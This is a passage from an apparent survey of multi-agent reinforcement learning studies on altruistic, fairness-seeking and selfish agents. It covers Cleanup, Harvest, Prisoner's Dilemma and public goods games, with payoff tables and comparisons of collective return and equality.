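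The failure of mixed groups doesn't quite show that guilty agents are exploitable. The guilty agents may keep cleaning while the selfish ones eat, and so fall behind them, or they may stop cleaning, in which case they stay even but no apples grow. The model suggests they stop, since a guilty agent eating among selfish eaters is ahead of nobody and has no reason to clean. The paper's measures, such as collective return and the amount of waste cleaned, describe the whole group, so they can't show which happened.

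Hughes and colleagues also tested weak altruists alongside free-riders to check that Cleanup was a dilemma. They disabled cleaning for some agents and got the others to clean by adding a small group reward to their individual rewards. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a later study of people playing Cleanup, an agent with four cleaners beside it earned more by free-riding than by cleaning too. The altruists therefore didn't deter free-riding. They could hardly earn less than they would if nobody cleaned, because every agent then earns nothing.

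### An altruist and an equality-seeker against the same opponent

Two-player games allow a cleaner comparison. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) paired learners with different preferences to play the same game 10,000 times, and repeated each pairing 100 times. The learners saw both players' previous moves and kept a running estimate of what each move was worth. They moved at random at first, then increasingly chose the move with the higher estimate.

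| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The Volunteer's Dilemma is another name for Chicken, in which a player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

The utilitarian learner's reward is the sum of both payoffs, which makes it an unconditional altruist with w = 1. The equality-seeking learner's reward is

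$$1 - \frac{|r_i - r_j|}{r_i + r_j}$$

which is 1 whenever the two payoffs are equal. The kindness-seeking learner gets 5 whenever it cooperates. The norm-following learner loses 5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated on the previous step, and otherwise gets 0.

This table shows the percentage of runs in which each outcome occurred at the end of training, when the utilitarian and the equality-seeker each faced a selfish learner.

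| Game | Selfish learner's partner | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only one cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Equality-seeking | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Utilitarian | about 43 | 0 | about 57 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Equality-seeking | 34 | 25 or less | 41 or more |
| Stag Hunt | Utilitarian | at least 57 | 0 | 43 or less |
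| Stag Hunt | Equality-seeking | 45 | 42 | 13 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner always defected. The utilitarian learner cooperated anyway and earned 1 per step while its opponent earned 4. It got none of the three kinds of protection, since it fell behind its opponent, earned less than the 2 it would have earned from mutual defection, and left its opponent better off than if both had cooperated. The equality-seeker also defected, so both players earned 2. That achieves parity and the floor but lowers the pair's total from 5 to 4.

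The equality-seeker's response also made defection worse for the selfish learner than lasting mutual cooperation, which would have earned it 3. The selfish learner never reached that outcome. It would have had to keep cooperating with a defecting partner, giving up 1 per step until the partner followed, to learn that cooperation earns more.

The utilitarian learner did better in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it averaged about 2.9 per step and the selfish learner about 4.6. That falls short of parity but is far above the game's floor of 1. In the Stag Hunt, it averaged at least 3.3, about the same as the equality-seeker, which averaged between 3.2 and 3.6. The selfish learner earned at least 4.6 with the utilitarian as its partner, but no more than 3.6 with the equality-seeker.

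Chance in early training may explain much of the variation in these two games. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both give an average payoff of 3, so a selfish learner initially has no reason to prefer either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 3. In the Stag Hunt, the selfish learner often kept defecting against a utilitarian that always cooperated. This was not successful free-riding, because the learner received 4 and would have received 5 by cooperating.

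The kindness-seeking and norm-following learners did no better than the utilitarian. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner exploited both in every run. This is surprising for the norm-follower, which Tennant and colleagues meant to be a conditional cooperator. But its reward only penalizes defecting against a cooperator. After the partner defects, the reward is 0 for either move. Since all the estimates start at 0 and cooperating never changes them, the two moves stay tied. The norm-follower's behavior towards a steady defector therefore depends on how the program breaks ties.

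They also tried a learner whose reward was half equality and half kindness. It behaved like the purely kind learner, and the selfish learner exploited it too. They found that only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive. Cooperating with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, while defecting scores 1 for equality and 0 for kindness, so defecting scores more overall only when the weight on equality is above 0.625.

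The equality-seeker was an unreliable partner for cooperative agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it exploited the utilitarian, kind and norm-following learners in 15 to 20 percent of runs. With much longer training, it learned to cooperate.

The equality-seeker's reward also differs from Fehr and Schmidt's formula because it leaves out the agent's own payoff, so it is the same whether both players defect or both cooperate. An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would also defect against a steady defector, but it would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and with a beta of at least 1/3 it would cooperate with a known cooperator in this game. Tennant and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence of how a fairness preference responds to defection, but they probably understate how well it cooperates.

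No experiment in this section tests both fixed-weight altruists and agents with Fehr and Schmidt's full formula against the same selfish learners in a game with more than two players. Cleanup would be a natural game for this test. Researchers could replace one to four members of a group with selfish learners and report what each type earned, which would also show whether guilty agents keep cleaning.

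### Choosing partners

An altruist might protect itself by avoiding defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose whom to play. There were nine types of agent: selfish, the four moral learners from the earlier paper, and four antisocial ones that did the reverse, such as seeking inequality. Each population of 16 had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw everybody's last move, picked a partner and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

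With a utilitarian majority, about 70 percent of the population cooperated by the end. Eleven of the 16 agents (69 percent) had cooperative preferences, so this is about the rate we would see if those eleven always cooperated and the other five never did. Consistent with this, the selfish agent's cooperation rate fell to 10 percent in the second half of training, so the eight altruists hardly changed its behavior.

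With an equality-seeking majority, the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40 percent of the time, much more than in most other populations. This is the closest any agent in these two studies came to deterring a selfish learner. But the population cooperated less than one with a utilitarian majority, and the equality-seekers cooperated only about 40 percent of the time.

Tennant and colleagues suggest that the equality-seekers' cooperation led the selfish agent to cooperate. Their cooperation alone can't explain this, since the selfish agent earns 1 more by defecting in any single round, whatever its partner does. Cooperating must raise its earnings in later rounds. It would if equality-seekers predicted the selfish agent's next move from its last one and tried to match it. An agent facing a perfect matcher earns 3 per round by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting. The researchers didn't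 test this explanation, and equality-seekers that cooperate only 40 percent of the time are far from perfect matchers.

Partner choice gave altruists limited protection. A utilitarian has a reason to prefer cooperators, since playing with one produces a total payoff of 6 instead of 4, but an agent could not refuse a partner that had picked it. In the population with a selfish majority, the selfish agents often picked utilitarian partners, probably because the utilitarians had learned to cooperate even with defectors. The other agents did not avoid the selfish ones much.

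The norm-following agents sought out defectors. Their only penalty was for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest partner was one that never cooperated. When they were the majority, they cooperated almost all the time, mostly with antisocial partners that defected against them. They earned the lowest game payoffs of any type but scored high by their own measure.

Selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more than the cooperative ones. It is harder to tell whether the cooperative agents earned at least 1, the payoff each player gets from mutual defection, because the paper reports the lower payoff in each pair, averaged over the population. This average was about 1.5 with a utilitarian or kind majority and between 0.5 and 1 in most of the other populations.

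### Selfish agents trained against altruists

In these experiments, both partners were learning at the same time. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) instead trained a set of agents with different preferences, froze them, and then trained a selfish agent to earn as much as it could from them. This is a harder test of whether a preference leaves an agent open to exploitation, because the selfish agent has a stable target.

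Social value orientation is a concept from psychology that describes how a person divides resources between themselves and others. Madhushani and colleagues express it as an angle θ, and each agent maximizes

$$r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

where the second reward is the average of the other players'. With two players, this is the same as a fixed altruism weight of w = tan θ. In the two-player games they used angles of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, which correspond to w of about −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7. The agent at −15 degrees is competitive, since it gains when its partner loses, and the last two care more about their partner than about themselves.

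Players collected green (cooperative) or red (defecting) resources on a grid. When one player hit the other with a beam, the mix each was carrying determined their payoffs, which were based on a Stag Hunt, Chicken or Prisoner's Dilemma. In all three games, agents with higher angles collected a larger share of green resources.

The selfish agent learned something different in each game.

| Game | What the selfish agent learned | Selfish agent's payoff against a full cooperator | The cooperator's payoff | Payoff if both defect |
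|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate with cooperators, defect against defectors | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | Defect against cooperators, cooperate with defectors | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always defect | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, altruists matched the selfish agent's payoff and met the floor, and the selfish agent had no reason to defect against them. A selfish agent trained only with other selfish agents learned to defect against everyone in this game, so meeting some altruists in training made it more cooperative. In Chicken, the altruists were above the floor but well behind the selfish agent, which learned to recognize cooperative partners and take advantage of them, and so treated aggressive partners better than generous ones.

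In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a full cooperator had no protection against selfish agents. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so an altruist with w of at least 2/3 cooperates with everybody, and the two most altruistic agents had no reason to respond to defection. Madhushani and colleagues found that all the frozen agents had learned unconditional strategies, either always cooperating or always defecting, so the best response to any of them is to defect.

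That lesson hurt the selfish agent's results with other partners. The researchers tested it with partners it had never met, including some that played tit-for-tat and some that stopped cooperating for good after one or two defections. They scaled its reward in each test so that the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it averaged 0.74, while selfish agents that had trained against each test partner averaged 1. To learn how to treat partners that retaliate, the selfish agent needed to train with some, and no fixed weight on others' reward had produced a partner that retaliated.

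### Language models with collective and selfish prompts

More recent tests use language models, whose preferences come from prompts or general training instead of an explicit formula. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mixed strategies from models prompted to be either collective or selfish in public goods games. With Claude and GPT, group welfare collapsed when only about 40 percent of the strategies were collective. With a selfish majority, GPT's groups came close to the lowest possible welfare, which results when everyone defects in every round. Among groups with selfish majorities, larger ones did worse.

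These collective strategies seem to have been conditional cooperators. In four-player games, they behaved somewhat like a player that cooperates as long as at least one of the other three does. Such a player tolerates two free-riders among its three groupmates. An inequity-averse agent whose alpha is at least as large as its beta would tolerate at most one, because it cooperates only if free-riders make up less than half of its groupmates. An unconditional altruist would tolerate all three.

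Gemini's strategies still tended to cooperate when all of them were prompted to be selfish, so welfare stayed fairly high. A selfish prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a selfish opponent, and a group's welfare can depend as much on the model as on the mix of prompts.

Training a model on a group's reward doesn't guarantee that it becomes an unconditional altruist either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained on collective rewards and tested on a public goods game that wasn't part of its training. Without punishment, contributions averaged 81 percent of the endowment after 100 training steps, fell to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered only to about half by step 200. With a punishment stage, they stayed near the maximum throughout. In Teo's experiments with smaller models, by contrast, punishment lowered contributions. An agent that really gave others' reward a fixed weight,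 high enough to make it contribute, would have contributed with or without punishment.

### When exploiters leave something for cooperators

Some people exploit others only partially. In Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment and several later ones, some people gave more as others gave more, up to about half of the endowment, and then gave less as others' contributions kept rising. About 10 percent of participants follow this hump-shaped pattern. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026), Otsubo, Kido and Mori studied what happens to unconditional cooperators in a population with such players.

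Their model is evolutionary. Each agent follows one of four fixed rules: always contribute, never contribute, match the others' average, or follow the hump-shaped pattern. Rules that earn more become more common in the next generation. The agents don't learn or have preferences about each other's rewards, so an unconditional cooperator acts like an altruist but survives only if its material payoff is high enough.

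The shared good has a threshold, like a hunt that succeeds only if enough people take part. In the simplest version, players receive nothing from the good unless average contributions exceed half the endowment, in which case each receives the full amount, which is 4.8 with m = 0.4 and 12 players. If all 12 are partial exploiters, the average never exceeds half and they receive nothing from the good. If an unconditional cooperator replaces one of them, the other 11 settle at giving 48 percent, which brings the average to 52 percent and secures the good.

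The cooperator then earns 4.8 and each exploiter about 5.3. The cooperator doesn't deter exploitation, since an exploiter that switched to full contributions would earn only 4.8. But the cooperator still earns far more than the floor of 1, and if it became an exploiter too, everybody would lose the good. Giving everything is therefore in its own material interest here, which is never true in the linear game.

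This allows partial exploitation and unconditional cooperation to coexist. In simulations with groups of 12 and a somewhat less abrupt threshold, about 56 percent of the population were partial exploiters and 23 percent were unconditional cooperators, and the overall contribution rate was about 56 percent. Without the hump-shaped rule, full free-riders took over in groups of nine or more. In groups of four, players who matched the others' average made up about 96 percent of the population, and partial exploiters slightly reduced cooperation. In groups of 16, full free-riders were the most common type and contributions fell to about 5 percent.

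The result depends on how exploiters set their limits. Otsubo and colleagues found that if exploiters cut back before the group reaches the threshold, their rule no longer benefits them and can undermine cooperation. Whether people adjust their limits to the thresholds they face is unknown. A selfish learner might find the right limit by trial and error, since it would lose its share of the good whenever it cut back too far.

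## Collective return when nobody free-rides

In the linear public goods game, a group of only altruists whose altruism weights are above the threshold always reaches the maximum collective return, which is 10 in the running example. A group of inequity-averse agents with enough guilt can also reach it, but may settle at any lower level down to 5.

With diminishing returns, neither design is sure to reach the maximum. In the earlier example, where a pot of size G pays each player 0.9G − 0.08G², the maximum collective return is 12.66. Moderate altruists earn 11.25 at w = 0.25 and 12.38 at w = 0.5. Inequity-averse agents with beta = 0.9 can reach 12.66, but they can still earn as little as 5. They can reach the maximum because none of them gains by cutting back from a common level as long as the next unit in the pot returns at least 0.1 to each player, and this holds up to full contributions.

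### When everybody defers

All five players can contribute to a pot at once, but only one agent can eat an apple. An altruist scores 1 if it eats the apple and w if another agent does, so when w is above 1, the altruist prefers to leave the apple to someone else. If every agent has that preference, the apple may go uneaten.

Suppose two such agents each decide whether to go for one apple, with an even chance of getting it if both go. If they behave alike and neither can gain by changing how often it goes, each goes with probability 2/(1 + w). At w = 3 each goes half the time, so nobody eats the apple in 25 percent of cases. At w = 9 this rises to 64 percent. The agents can avoid this waste if one always eats and the other always waits, but then the outcome is completely unequal.

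In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) found both problems among learning agents. They point out that the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut described something similar in 1978. In many two-player games, if one player acts to maximize the other's outcome, the second player does better by following its own interest than by being equally selfless.

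Their agents aim at a ratio of rewards. Each agent compares the others' average reward with its own, expresses the ratio as an angle, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from a target angle:

$$\theta_i=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),\qquad U_i=r_i-v\,\left|\theta^{\text{target}}-\theta_i\right|$$

Here v sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0 degrees describes a selfish agent, 45 degrees an agent that wants its reward to equal the others' average, and 90 degrees an agent that wants all the reward to go to others.

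These agents match neither of the two formulas exactly. An agent with a 90-degree target that earns nothing has no penalty whether the others average 1 apple or 100, whereas an altruist's score would rise with every apple the others earned. An agent with a 45-degree target is penalized for being ahead or behind, like an inequity-averse agent, but its penalty depends on the ratio between its earnings and the others' average, so earning 2 apples against an average of 1 is penalized as much as earning 200 against 100.

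McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode of Cleanup or HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches, each of which survives as long as one apple is left in it. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the mean collective return and an equality score, which is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

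| Population's target angle | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° (equal shares) | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 15° | −0.1 | 0.34 | 553.4 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 2.0 | 0.40 | 658.7 | 0.94 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
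| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

In the all-altruist populations, most agents did the cooperative work, and a few collected the apples against their own preferences. This lowered collective return more in Cleanup than in HarvestPatch, probably because cooperating in HarvestPatch means holding back. A few agents can harvest the patches that the others leave alone.

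Fixed roles also work badly when groups keep changing. If 6 of the 30 agents eat and the other 24 only clean, a random group of five contains no eater about 30 percent of the time, and nobody eats the apples its cleaning produces. Mixed targets help because they make some agents readier to eat than others. In a mixed Cleanup population that performed well, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and in a similar HarvestPatch population they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch.

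The near-zero return of the equal-shares agents in Cleanup is weaker evidence about fairness than it seems. A target of equal shares does not by itself give an agent a reason to clean, because the shares are equal whether each agent gets 1 apple or 300. McKee and colleagues also chose the strength v by testing only altruistic populations, so it was not tuned for the equal-shares agents.

### When the reward hides who did the work

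Altruists can also learn slowly at w = 1, where each agent learns from the group's total reward and so has no preference about who eats. That total includes a lot of variation the agent doesn't cause. If the rewards of five agents vary independently and by the same amount, the total has five times the variance of one agent's reward. Eating an apple that would otherwise go to waste adds 1 to both the agent's own reward and the total, so the agent needs about five times as much experience to detect the effect in the total.

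Cleaning, by contrast, raises everyone's reward, so its effect on the total is five times its effect on the agent's own reward. This more than makes up for the extra noise. Sharing rewards therefore makes cleaning easier to learn and eating harder. It can also cause the lazy-agent problem, in which some agents stop learning the task. McKee and colleagues describe the specialists in their altruistic populations as a variant of this problem, because these agents ignored their own harvest and worked for the shared reward.

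*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from Cleanup with seven agents and short, 100-step episodes. When every agent maximized the sum of all rewards, the group's harvest leveled off at around 40 apples. Only two agents learned to eat, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents.

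They then replaced the sum of rewards with a sum of logarithms. If V is the total reward an agent expects to earn, agent i maximizes

$$J_i=\log V_i+a\sum_{j\neq i}\log V_j$$

With a = 1, an extra apple is worth 0.41 for an agent that expects 2 and 0.05 for an agent that expects 20. So if two agents expect 3 and 5 apples, both prefer that the next one go to the agent that expects 3. The group's harvest rose to about 120 apples, and all seven agents ate similar amounts.

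Partial altruism did better still. Of the values tested with the main learning algorithm, groups ate the most apples at a = 0.7 and the fewest at a = 1. A second algorithm did best at a = 0.5, though its training was very unstable. Xu and colleagues explain that agents with a below 1 have more reason to learn to harvest for themselves, but at a = 0.2 they are too selfish to coordinate the cleaning.

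The result for the summed reward may partly reflect short training. The agents had 300,000 steps to learn, and with more they might have learned to use the noisier signal. The apples also grew back so quickly that, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, seven agents put little pressure on the supply.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use a more general formula that combines the two preferences:

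$$u_i=\left(\sum_j w_{ij}R_j^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

R is the total reward each agent goes on to earn, the weights set how much agent i cares about each agent including itself, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much it cares about equality. Suppose two agents can earn either 16 and 4 or 9 each, and both rewards have a weight of one half. At ρ = 1, which is plain altruism, the unequal outcome scores higher, 10 to 9. As ρ approaches 0, the score becomes the geometric mean, and the equal outcome scores higher, 9 to 8. With a very negative ρ, only the poorer agent's reward counts. An agent ignores inequality at ρ = 1, not at ρ = 0 as Wei and colleagues write. At ρ = 0 it has the same kind of preference as Xu and colleagues' agents.

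Wei and colleagues report that groups with this combined preference earned more in Cleanup and Harvest than selfish or inequity-averse groups, and shared the reward more equally. Their main comparison leaves out purely altruistic groups, which usually earn the highest total reward.

### Three games and three preferences

Mohamed and colleagues compared groups made up entirely of one design in three games. Cleanup requires labor, Commons Harvest (their version of Harvest) requires restraint, and Escape Room requires volunteers. In Escape Room with a group of five, at least three agents must pull a lever at the same time, each losing 1, to open a door that gives a reward of 10 to every agent standing at it. The group's maximum return is 17 per episode, with three agents at −1 and two at 10.

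Agents had one of three preferences, all based on smoothed rewards. The altruists add a multiple of the others' average to their own reward. The second type, labeled social value orientation, adds a weighted mix of the agent's own smoothed reward and the others' average. These agents have no target ratio, unlike McKee and colleagues' agents, so this is another form of fixed-weight altruism. The third type has the two inequality penalties.

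For each preference, some agents saw the others' true rewards and some estimated them. An estimating agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same method to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding the estimates to the agent's reward, and also using them only to adjust how strongly the agent reinforces each action. In some versions, the agent also estimated the others' upcoming rewards, which the paper calls a look-ahead.

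They tuned each type of learner on three seeds, meaning three training runs with different random starting points. Cleanup with five agents had 108 candidate settings. They scored each candidate by its average result minus one standard deviation, which penalizes settings whose results vary between seeds, and then tested the winning settings in eight new training runs. They tuned and tested separately for collective return and for Nash welfare, which is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns. Nash welfare is close to the average when shares are equal and falls towards zero if anyone earns almost nothing.

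### Cleanup: the same harvest, divided differently

The results below are for five agents, with settings chosen for collective return. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals over the eight runs.

| Preference | Others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | – | 248 ± 198 | 5 | 37 |
| Altruism | True | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 70 |
| Altruism | Estimated, in the reward | 1,512 ± 140 | 0 | 85 |
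| Altruism | Estimated, in the learning update | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 | 214 |
| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 ± 316 | 5 | 65 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 ± 107 | 96 | 178 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 | 270 |

The altruists that saw true rewards collected six times as many apples as the selfish agents, but their poorest member earned nothing. The two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead collected about 12 percent fewer apples than the altruists, and each ate about a fifth of them. They split the cleaning a little less evenly, with the two lowest earners doing 51 percent instead of the 40 percent they would do under an equal split.

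The altruists' altruism was too weak for deference to explain their split. The best settings for true-reward altruists put a weight of only 0.01 on the others' average smoothed reward in groups of three, and 0.03 in groups of seven. If smoothed rewards fade by 5 percent per step, both weights give a w of about 0.1, so these agents would much rather eat an apple than leave it to a neighbor. But even a small weight can keep an agent at the river, because its cleaning feeds the whole group. In the seven-agent group the others ate 2,609 apples, which at w = 0.1 is worth about 260 to a cleaner that eats none.

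Among agents that saw true rewards, groups with strong guilt ate no apples on any tuning seed. With the same rate of fading, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone brings penalties totaling 20 times beta. At beta = 0.03 the agent still gains 0.4 from the apple, but at beta = 0.1 the penalties are twice the apple's reward. Mohamed and colleagues therefore ended up with a weak penalty for true-reward agents.

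Mohamed and colleagues suggest that seeing true rewards hindered the agents, because a cleaner looks poor even when apples are about to grow for it. The look-ahead counts those apples and shrinks the gap. It is probably the main reason the estimating agents did better. Adding it roughly doubled their return, so without it they would have earned around 680, less than the inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards. Estimation alone was therefore no advantage. The researchers say they didn't test their explanations directly.

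The look-ahead helped only when agents could see the whole map. When each agent saw just the 15 by 15 cells around itself, inequity-averse agents with a look-ahead harvested nothing, whether they used true or estimated rewards. Altruists that saw true rewards collected about 1,900 apples in this setting after somewhat longer training, but their poorest member again earned nothing.

### Escape Room: the price of taking turns

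A small altruism weight w is enough to motivate cooperation in Escape Room. If two agents are already pulling the lever, a third loses 1 by joining them and gives 10 to each of the two at the door, so it gains if w is above 0.05. Selfish agents never learned to open the door. Altruistic and inequity-averse groups that saw true rewards both earned the maximum of 17 in every run.

Inequity aversion still left the outcome unequal here. In the best setting, with beta = 1 and no envy, the same three agents took the penalty at the lever in every episode. An agent at the door earns 10 and loses 8.25 to guilt about those three, which still leaves it better off than staying away.

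Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread the burden by giving each agent a running record of what everyone had earned in past episodes and discounting its gains if it had been ahead. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards then shared the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, but collective return fell from 17 to 13.1.

The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 percent of the time, roughly independently of the others, and five such agents produce exactly three pullers only 18 percent of the time. For altruistic agents with the same kind of record, replacing the private estimates with one accurate shared record made little difference. The agents knew who had been pulling the lever but had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

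### Commons Harvest and the fining beam

In Commons Harvest, groups of seven selfish agents collected 211 apples and divided them fairly evenly, with 28 going to the poorest agent. Altruists that saw true rewards collected 657, but one agent took about 560 and the poorest got less than 1. The social value orientation agents collected the most, 744, but their poorest agent got only 3. Caring about others tripled the harvest here, but nearly all of the gain went to one or a few agents.

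Inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards ended with an average collective return of −1,935, which is possible only if they fined each other heavily. But the confidence interval is ±4,576, and one run probably accounts for most of the loss. One group at about −15,500 and seven near zero would produce almost exactly this average and interval, and if no group earned much above zero, almost no other set of results would. A return of −15,500 means about 300 hits with the fining beam per episode. The other seven groups would have harvested almost nothing, which fits the paper's description of agents that nearly stop eating or fire at one another.

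Hughes and colleagues found the opposite in 2018, when envy raised the collective return in Harvest even after the losses to fines. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the learning algorithm, so it is hard to say which one mattered. Altruists that added estimated rewards to their own also fought with the beam, and they averaged −1,604 with an equally wide interval. In groups of nine, altruists that saw true rewards averaged −2,268, and the inequity-averse agents did even worse.

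In groups of seven, inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead avoided heavy losses. Their tuned setting had only weak envy, which gave them little reason to fire. They collected 271 apples, barely more than the selfish groups, and their poorest agent got almost nothing. Agents that ignored each other but had their own rewards rescaled did better, with 302 apples for the group and 31 for the poorest member, and had the highest Nash welfare in the game. An equal division in this game is therefore weak evidence that agents care about each other.

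### How large the price is

The table compares altruists with the best fairness-minded group in the same experiment. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiment, the altruists saw true rewards. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, the altruists had the 90-degree target, and the equal-shares agents were the fairness-minded group.

| Experiment | Altruists' return | Best fairness-minded group | Shortfall |
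|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 5 agents (Mohamed) | 17 | 17 | 0% |
| Cleanup, 3 agents (Mohamed) | 1,010 | 820 | 19% |
| Cleanup, 5 agents (Mohamed) | 1,530 | 1,353 | 12% |
| Cleanup, 7 agents (Mohamed) | 2,609 | 1,069 | 59% |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents (Mohamed) | 657 | 271 | 59% |
| HarvestPatch (McKee) | 1,553 | 666 | 57% |
| Cleanup (McKee) | 564 | 1 | 100% |

The 12 percent figure for five agents is the most favorable result for fairness in a game of labor or restraint. In groups of seven, fairness-minded agents gave up more than half of the harvest. The gap may be wider because Mohamed and colleagues chose the fair agents' settings for Nash welfare and the altruists' settings for collective return. The best fair design also changed with group size. Inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards did best in groups of three but collected only 345 apples in groups of seven.

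Inequity aversion is also the harder design to get working. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents, like selfish ones, failed to learn effectively in Cleanup with four agents. It attributes this to inequity aversion relying too heavily on individual rewards in a game where agents need the group's reward. Hughes et al. and Mohamed et al. both got inequity-averse groups to clean, so the failure may be due as much to the implementation as to the preference.

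On this evidence, small differences in total return mean little. In the new runs of five-agent Cleanup, social value orientation agents collected 1,710 apples with the setting Mohamed and colleagues chose for Nash welfare and 1,405 with the one they chose for collective return. That gap of about 300 apples between two settings of the same learner is larger than the gap of 177 between the altruists and the best inequity-averse agents. The altruists' inequality is much more consistent. With true rewards and settings chosen for collective return, the poorest altruist in Cleanup earned nothing in groups of three, five and seven.

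## When a payoff gap is not free-riding

An inequity-averse agent never checks who contributed. It compares earnings, so it is protected from free-riders only if whoever earns more has contributed less. The public goods game guarantees this, because everyone starts with the same endowment and draws the same share of the pot. Suppose instead that endowments and returns differ between players, and that each player also has some good or bad luck, ε. If G is the size of the pot, player j's lead over player i is

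$$r_j - r_i = (g_i - g_j) + (e_j - e_i) + (m_j - m_i)\,G + (\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i)$$

Only the difference in contributions, g, reflects free-riding. But the agent's penalties depend on the whole sum, so a lead of 1 has the same effect whether the other player withheld a unit, started with an extra one or gained one by luck. The agent can also miss a free-rider, because one with bad luck may not be ahead of anyone.

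### A lucky neighbor

Suppose one of the five players receives an extra unit every round, and everybody knows it. All five have alpha = 1 and beta = 0.9, and before the windfall they all contributed everything and earned 2 each. If they keep contributing everything, the lucky player earns 3 and the other four are 1 behind, as they would be behind a free-rider. Each of the four gains about 0.18 by withholding its unit, and contributions unravel as before.

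The lucky player still contributes, because it is ahead of everyone and giving up its unit costs 0.6 but relieves 0.9 of guilt. In the only stable outcome, it contributes its whole unit, the other four contribute nothing, and all five earn 1.4. The collective return falls from 10 to 7 despite the extra unit, and it would have been 11 if everyone had kept contributing. Envy causes this loss. With alpha = 0 and the same beta, the four would keep contributing, since withholding a unit would save each of them 0.6 but add 0.675 of guilt.

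Fines don't help either. If it costs an agent 0.2 to remove one unit of another's payoff, the four envious agents fine the lucky player until all five earn about 1.95, which lowers the collective return from 11 to 9.7. The threat of a fine may be enough to make a free-rider contribute, but the lucky player already contributes everything, so the others would fine it every round.

Fairness-based preferences penalize luck even when it evens out over time. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two agents gets an apple. The winner scores 1 − beta and the loser scores −alpha, so with these preferences each agent averages −0.45. Before the flip, both would prefer that there were no apple. An altruist with w = 0.5 averages 0.75 from the same coin flip. Comparing running totals instead of single apples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

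### A cleaner waiting for its apples

In Cleanup, a payoff gap may only reflect timing. Wei and colleagues point out that inequity-averse agents compare past rewards, so an agent cleaning the river looks poor to them even when its work is about to produce apples.

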